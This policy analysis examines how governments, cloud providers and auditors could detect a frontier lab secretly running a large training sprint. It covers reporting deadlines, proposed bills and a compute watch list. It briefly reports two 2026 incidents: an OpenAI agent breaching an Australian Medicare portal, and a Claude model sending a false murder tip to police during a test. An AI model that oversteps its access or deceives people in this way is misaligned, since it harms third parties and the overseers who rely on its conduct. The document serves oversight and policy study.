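Coordination gets harder as contenders multiply, because each one must trust more rivals and any of them can break the agreement. On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signatories include the largest supplier of chips and five of the six companies that could have attempted a run of 10²⁷ FLOP at the end of 2025. They could be brought together because there are so few of them. But the accord is one page long, and President Trump described it as only "morally binding". Basu says it formalises self-regulation and refers vaguely to future laws.

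Having few contenders also creates a legal problem. Six dominant companies that agree to slow down look a lot like a cartel, even if their reasons are good. An agreement among thirty small developers would raise less antitrust concern, but it would be harder to reach, and violations would be harder to notice.

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a pact between rivals in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the rewards of leading are high, the pact holds only for certain sizes of gap between the two. A breakthrough that many holders of computing capacity could exploit would quickly change the gaps between them, and could undo a pact they had only recently made.

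Slowing a race through the owners of data centres would be harder than it looks, even though OpenAI and Anthropic rent chips from most of the five largest. An owner can delay a tenant's new chips much more easily than it can stop the tenant from racing ahead on chips it already rents. Google and Microsoft would also be restraining a competitor, which invites another antitrust suit. Oracle has no frontier model of its own to favour, but it would lose rental income.

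How well a pact between the five would work depends on how much computing the new method needs. At the end of 2025, hardly any other owner had enough chips for a 90-day run of 10²⁷ FLOP. Two American companies, CoreWeave and xAI, did, and so would the Chinese state if it pooled its companies' chips. Agreements with CoreWeave and xAI would therefore cover most of the other owners outside China that could do such a run. For a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the five would need agreements with perhaps dozens of other owners.

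## What oversight bodies would see, and what they could do in time

A lab that has agreed to slow down might still start a sprint, and its partners would want to find out in time to act. As of December 2026, most rules for large AI models apply when a company releases a model or something goes wrong, and a sprint could finish before either happens.

Suppose a lab in OpenAI's position at the end of 2025 finds a better training method. It rents 1.74 million H100e from several cloud companies and moves 600,000 of them to the new method. After tests and preparation, it starts a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP on day 28. At 40 per cent utilisation, the run passes 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold in EU law, in about 12 hours. It passes 10²⁶, California's threshold, on its fifth day, and finishes on day 77. The lab then uses the model for its own research and releases it about three months later, if at all.

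### Who would know, and when

A few researchers would know about the breakthrough within days. By the time managers stopped other teams' experiments, hundreds of employees might realise that something important had happened. California protects some of them, mainly those who assess safety risks, if they warn the authorities about a serious danger to the public. But starting a large training run isn't illegal, and a researcher excited about the results has little reason to report it.

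The cloud companies would see a change around day 28, when one enormous job replaced thousands of small ones. They can measure network traffic and power use, but their contracts usually bar them from inspecting a customer's code and data. No federal law requires them to report an American customer's training run.

The power companies would see even less. With the mix of chips OpenAI was using, 600,000 H100e draw about 670 megawatts, and they were probably drawing nearly as much the week before. Demand might swing more sharply than usual because chips in a single run tend to pause together while they exchange results, but any large run causes such swings.

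| Who | Earliest sign | When | What they still wouldn't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab's staff | Results of small tests | First days | Whether the method works at full scale |
| Cloud companies | One job takes over a large block of chips | About day 28 | What the method is |
| Power companies | Larger swings in demand | Day 28, if at all | Who is training what |
| European Commission | A notification, if the lab plans to sell the model in Europe | By day 42 | How capable the model will be |
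| US evaluators | A request to test the model before release | After day 77 | What the lab has already done with it |
| Chip sellers | An order for more chips | After the run, or never | Almost everything |

### The deadlines in force

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a systemic risk. Its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold, or of learning that it will. If managers approved the imagined run on day 28, the developer would have until day 42 to notify the Commission, and the run would then have five weeks left. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP on the same chips would have finished nine days before that deadline.

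The lab might not have to notify anyone. The Act exempts research and development before a model goes on the market. Its preamble also leaves out models that a company uses purely for internal processes, provided they aren't essential to a product or service and don't affect people's rights. A lab that meant to keep its model for research could argue that both exclusions apply.

Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, and order a company to restrict a model's availability in the European market or withdraw it. It can also fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company that earned Anthropic's third-quarter revenue in every quarter, 3 per cent would be about $2 billion, close to the $2.3 billion cost of renting the chips for the imagined run at $3.30 per H100e-hour. A fine that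 size might deter a lab, but withdrawing the model from Europe would not stop the lab from using it in Texas.

California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Developers must publish a report when they release a model, but they don't have to tell the state when they start a training run. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also explain how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use, and send summaries of their internal-use risk assessments to the state every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. A 77-day sprint would fit between two quarterly summaries. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, less than 0.05 per cent of the rent for the run.

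New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on requiring developers to adopt and publish safety frameworks. These frameworks describe how a company intends to handle danger, but they don't give regulators notice of a particular run.

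| Rule | What starts the clock | Time allowed | Effect on the imagined sprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Learning that a run will pass 10²⁵ FLOP | 2 weeks | Notice by day 42, unless an exemption applies |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Learning of a serious incident | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | None unless something goes wrong |
| SB 53, incidents | Discovering a critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | None unless something goes wrong |
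| SB 53, internal use | The calendar | About 3 months | Summary may arrive after day 77 |
| RAISE Act, from January | Determining that a safety incident has occurred | 72 hours | None unless something goes wrong |

### How quickly companies reported the incidents of 2026

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal. The government didn't hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The delay was about as long as the imagined sprint.

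In July a Claude model sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website during one of Anthropic's tests. Anthropic disclosed the case in October. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026) reports that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable. Disclosure can be faster, as when METR published an independent investigation of the attack on Hugging Face in August, the month after it happened.

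A 15-day deadline might not have helped much, because it runs from when the company discovers the incident. A break-in that hurts nobody also might not count as an incident under the state laws. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares those laws with a federal draft from June 2026 and finds that the state definitions generally require actual harm, such as death, injury or loss of property. They also cover a model that deceives its developer to escape control. California's reports go to California, so they would be little use to Australia.

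In both cases the company had a clear reason to tell someone, because its software had interfered with somebody else's system. A lab rushing to exploit a research breakthrough would have no victim to inform and a commercial reason to stay quiet, so it would probably take longer to tell the government than OpenAI did in June.

### What the evaluators can do

The US government's evaluator is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. In June, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) noted that an executive order had set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. The reviews may be less voluntary in practice. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the Trump administration's current approach as amounting to approval before release. Either way, the review begins when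 a lab wants to release a model.

Reviews also require staff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that a check before release binds companies only as far as CAISI has the staff and tools to keep up with every frontier model. In 2025 Britain's AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff and a budget of about £66 million a year, but it relied on developers agreeing to let it test their models. The EU's AI Office had about 125 people at the time. It has legal powers that the British institute lacks, but its staff also have to handle the rest of the AI Act.

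Governments can move fast when they already know about a model. A press release from Rep. Lieu's office, promoting a bill to require an off switch for AI systems, says the Commerce Department used an export law to shut down Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 because of their hacking abilities. Lieu calls this an awkward use of the law. The case suggests that the department could find a legal basis for interrupting a sprint, though a court might reject it, and the department would first have to find out about the sprint.

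Outside auditors may soon be better placed to notice when computing capacity is redirected. Six companies have agreed to hire them by 31 December and have set January dates for control standards and board reviews, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). The deadlines come from the nonbinding September accord with the White House, a four-point plan built around audits and internal controls, according to *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball).

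An auditor who visits once a year would probably miss an 11-week sprint. METR's assessment at Anthropic took 11 weeks, so evaluators who started a similar one on the day of the discovery would finish at the same time as the training run. Auditors already working inside the lab could spot the sprint within days if their contracts let them see how the lab uses its chips. They would also need permission to warn the government.

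### Holders outside the rules

The United States used to have a rule that came closer to what an oversight body needs. President Biden's October 2023 order required companies planning to train a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP to report their plans to the government. It also required anyone with a computing cluster above 10²⁰ operations a second at a single site to report its location and total computing power. That threshold is about 50,000 H100s counting 8-bit operations, or 100,000 counting 16-bit ones. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

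The revoked order had gaps as well. The Commerce Department had proposed collecting the reports each quarter, so a lab that made its discovery just after filing could have finished an 11-week sprint before the next report. An owner could also have spread its chips across several sites, each below the threshold. But unlike the current state laws, the order applied to companies that own chips but don't train models.

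| Case | EU AI Act | SB 53 and RAISE | Biden's order (revoked) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI trains a 10²⁷ FLOP model for internal use | Arguable | Risk summaries, probably late | Planned run reported |
| CoreWeave or Oracle holds the chips but trains nothing | No duty | No duty | Large sites reported |
| Huawei trains a model in Inner Mongolia for use in China | No duty | No duty | No duty |
| A start-up matches a frontier model with 10²⁴ FLOP | Only if the Commission designates it | No duty | No duty |

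The first case worries campaigners most. In a September letter to Senate leaders, published by ARI (2026), a coalition complained that neither lawmakers nor the public has "any meaningful insight" into what unreleased models can do. It asked for independent evaluation of new models both before companies use them internally and before they sell them.

The rules don't cover owners such as CoreWeave because they are triggered by a model and apply to its developer. The public learned that Colossus 1 had passed from SpaceX to Anthropic because the companies chose to announce it and SpaceX was about to sell shares.

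Training a model abroad does not necessarily put a company outside these laws. If OpenAI trains a model in Abu Dhabi, SB 53 applies just as it would in Texas, and the EU Act covers any model sold in Europe. The laws do not reach holders that do no business in California or Europe. A Chinese company training for the Chinese market would not have to report under either law, and neither would an Emirati ministry that built a model for itself.

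Oversight is hardest when a breakthrough reduces the compute that training requires. After a tenfold gain in efficiency, a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP would match an older one of 10²⁶, but SB 53 wouldn't apply to it. The European Commission can designate a model below its own compute threshold as a systemic risk based on the model's capabilities, but someone has to bring the model to the Commission's attention first.

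### The bills in Congress

Three bills, none of which is law, would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the federal government block dangerous models, as Hashim and colleagues explain.

The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December, would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model. In the imagined sprint, that requirement would apply at roughly day 168, after the lab had been using the model for three months.

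Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act has changed since July, and the revised version sets no binding federal safety standards. The July version used compute, revenue and spending thresholds to decide whom it covered, and let the new regulator raise them by rule (Office of Rep. Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). After a breakthrough that made small runs much more powerful, the regulator would want to lower the compute threshold instead.

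The SAFE AI Act would come closest to catching the sprint itself. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies and have them test models before internal use, so they would have to see the new model by day 77 and would probably hear about the run much earlier. CAISI could also require a company to stay within limits on how fast its models' abilities grow, or on "inputs to the development of frontier models". Chips are an obvious input, so CAISI might be able to cap how many a lab uses for one run.

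The bill's drawback is that most of it would take 18 months to start. If Congress passed it in March 2027, evaluators might not be in place until September 2028. The AI Futures Project expects AI to have overtaken the best human AI researchers by then. The Commerce Secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt a model, but these are hard to use against a project nobody has reported.

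The sponsors published only an outline of the bill in November and were still asking for comments on the text. The bill has one Republican backer, Celeste Maloy. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) says the bill would include incident reporting and civil penalties, and would leave states free to adopt stronger rules.

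The bills also differ on who does the testing. MONITOR and FRONTIER would rely on independent private organisations, while SAFE would use government staff. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that, with only about five frontier labs to test, government testing could be faster and more independent than a private testing industry built from nothing.

A narrower proposal, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would direct CAISI to track how well AI systems can research and develop their successors, according to Rep. Whitesides's office. That would help officials judge how much a sprint might achieve, but not detect that one had begun.

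### Cloud checks and chip-location rules

Cloud companies are the outsiders most likely to notice a sprint, so several proposals would make them report it. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report any that trained large models that could be used for malicious hacking. The Biden administration did not finish the rule. A version that covered domestic customers would require cloud companies to confirm who each customer is, add up the chips that customer is renting, and tell the government when a job passes a set size.

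A customer could try to avoid the limit by splitting a run between providers, which Kryś and colleagues call compute structuring. If four providers each did a quarter of a 10²⁶ FLOP run, each would see only 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. They might spot the traffic between their sites, but only if they shared information, and the traffic can be sparse. Volunteers trained INTELLECT-1 over the internet on machines that synchronised only once every 38 minutes. Splitting the much larger imagined run four ways wouldn't hide it, because each provider would still see 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

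Checks on cloud customers would miss Google and Meta, which train on chips they own. The checks would also give Google and Microsoft a legal reason to watch customers that compete with them. A cloud provider's compliance staff should therefore report directly to the government, not through the provider's AI lab.

The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would address smuggling by requiring exported AI chips to have a way to confirm their location. One method is to send a chip a signal from a server at a known location and time the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres from the server. This could distinguish a chip in Malaysia from one in northern China, but it would be hard to tell this way whether one of the H200s in Hong Kong had moved across the border to Shenzhen.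 The method also doesn't show what a chip is computing.

### Reporting how labs divide their compute

A government that wants to detect a sprint could ask labs how they are using their chips. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures of how far AI is automating AI research, including one that tracks how a company divides its compute among pretraining, mid-training, post-training, evaluation, experiments, internal inference and serving customers.

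The measure would detect several kinds of sprint. In the imagined case, a single run would take 34 per cent of the lab's compute, mostly diverted from experiments. If the lab exploited a breakthrough through mass inference, there might be no large run, but internal inference would rise relative to the compute used for customers. Chan and colleagues suggest that such a shift could indicate more automated research.

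Labs probably have most of the data already, because they track compute closely to control costs and plan large runs. They would need to agree on categories of computing job, and software could label each job automatically. The data is highly sensitive because it shows how a company's resources compare with its rivals', so Chan and colleagues suggest confidential reports to governments, possibly combined into totals for the whole industry.

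Industry totals would be a poor way to detect a sprint. The five largest American labs used about 6.1 million H100e at the end of 2025, so moving 600,000 would change their combined figures by about 10 percentage points. A 49-day run would change the quarterly average by only 5 points. That could easily look like normal variation, and the totals wouldn't show which lab was responsible. Governments need separate figures for each lab, more often than once a quarter.

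Oversight bodies would also have to interpret the figures. A more efficient method can reduce the compute an activity needs, and a rush of customers can change how compute is split between internal and external use. Chan and colleagues warn that many of their measures show automation only after it has happened, and that companies might understate it for fear of government intervention.

### A watch list

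The list below is a starting point for an official, or for an outside group with good contacts. Its thresholds are based on the size of the runs. About 30,000 H100e can complete a 10²⁶ FLOP run in roughly 90 days, and 100,000 can complete it in 29 days. Weekly reports would leave at least three weeks to respond to the 29-day run. With 600,000 H100e, the same run takes five days, so only advance notice would help.

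| Holder | What to ask | How often | What should prompt a call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier labs that rent | Compute by use, and the largest current and planned jobs | Weekly, with 48 hours' notice of any job above 100,000 H100e | Most experiments stop within a week, or internal inference doubles in a month |
| Google, Meta and SpaceXAI | The same, plus chips moved from products or customers | Weekly | A major product loses a tenth of its chips |
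| Cloud companies and neoclouds | Each tenant's total and its largest connected block | Monthly, and after any large change | A tenant joins blocks into a cluster of more than 30,000 H100e, or an owner takes chips back |
| Gulf projects and other foreign hosts | Chips running, tenants and changes of user | Quarterly | Chips pass from an American tenant to a ministry or national company |
| Public laboratories | Jobs that displace the normal research programme | Quarterly | A laboratory clears most of its machine |
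| Chinese sites | Satellite images, customs data and overseas rentals, since officials can't expect answers | Monthly | Beijing releases the Hong Kong stockpile or sends most new chips to one team |
| Small labs | Published results and hiring | Continuously | Another team confirms a tenfold gain in efficiency |

Officials should call the lab and ask whether it has a new method, how large it expects the run to be, which tests it will do before using the model internally, and what result would make it stop. An answer such as "we are training the next version of our usual model" may well be true, and the cloud companies' reports would help officials check the size of the run.

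The case in the last row of the table needs a different response. Once a small lab's efficiency gain is public, calling that lab is less urgent than calling the holders that could apply its method to a hundred times as many chips.

### Objections

Companies will object to the cost of reporting. This objection is weak for the largest labs, which already have to know where their chips are, but stronger for small clouds and universities. It therefore makes sense to exempt anyone with fewer than 30,000 H100e from routine reports, although this would make methods that need little compute even harder to detect.

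Leaks are a more serious problem. A leaked report that a lab had suddenly stopped all its experiments could tip off rivals even without technical details, as OpenAI's announcement of o1-preview did. Few officials should see the reports, and the reports should leave out test scores and descriptions of the method. They could still leak, and they would give China's intelligence services another target.

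Confidentiality also matters because, in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, openness makes a race more dangerous when small leads are decisive. A government that receives every lab's figures in confidence can monitor the race without showing each lab how close its rivals are.

Labs often start large runs, and most have nothing to do with a breakthrough, so most notices would be false alarms. If five labs each started one job a month above 100,000 H100e, officials would get 60 notices a year, or just over one a week. A small team could follow up on all of them by phone. The greater danger is that after a hundred ordinary answers, officials would pay little attention to the next notice.

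A lab could also lie, or label its main run as an experiment. If a lab rents its computing capacity, a government could compare the lab's report with its cloud provider's, and a block of 600,000 H100e is hard to leave out of both. Google's and Meta's reports can't be checked this way. Both companies have agreed to hire auditors by the end of December, and those auditors could check the reports if the companies let them see the job records.
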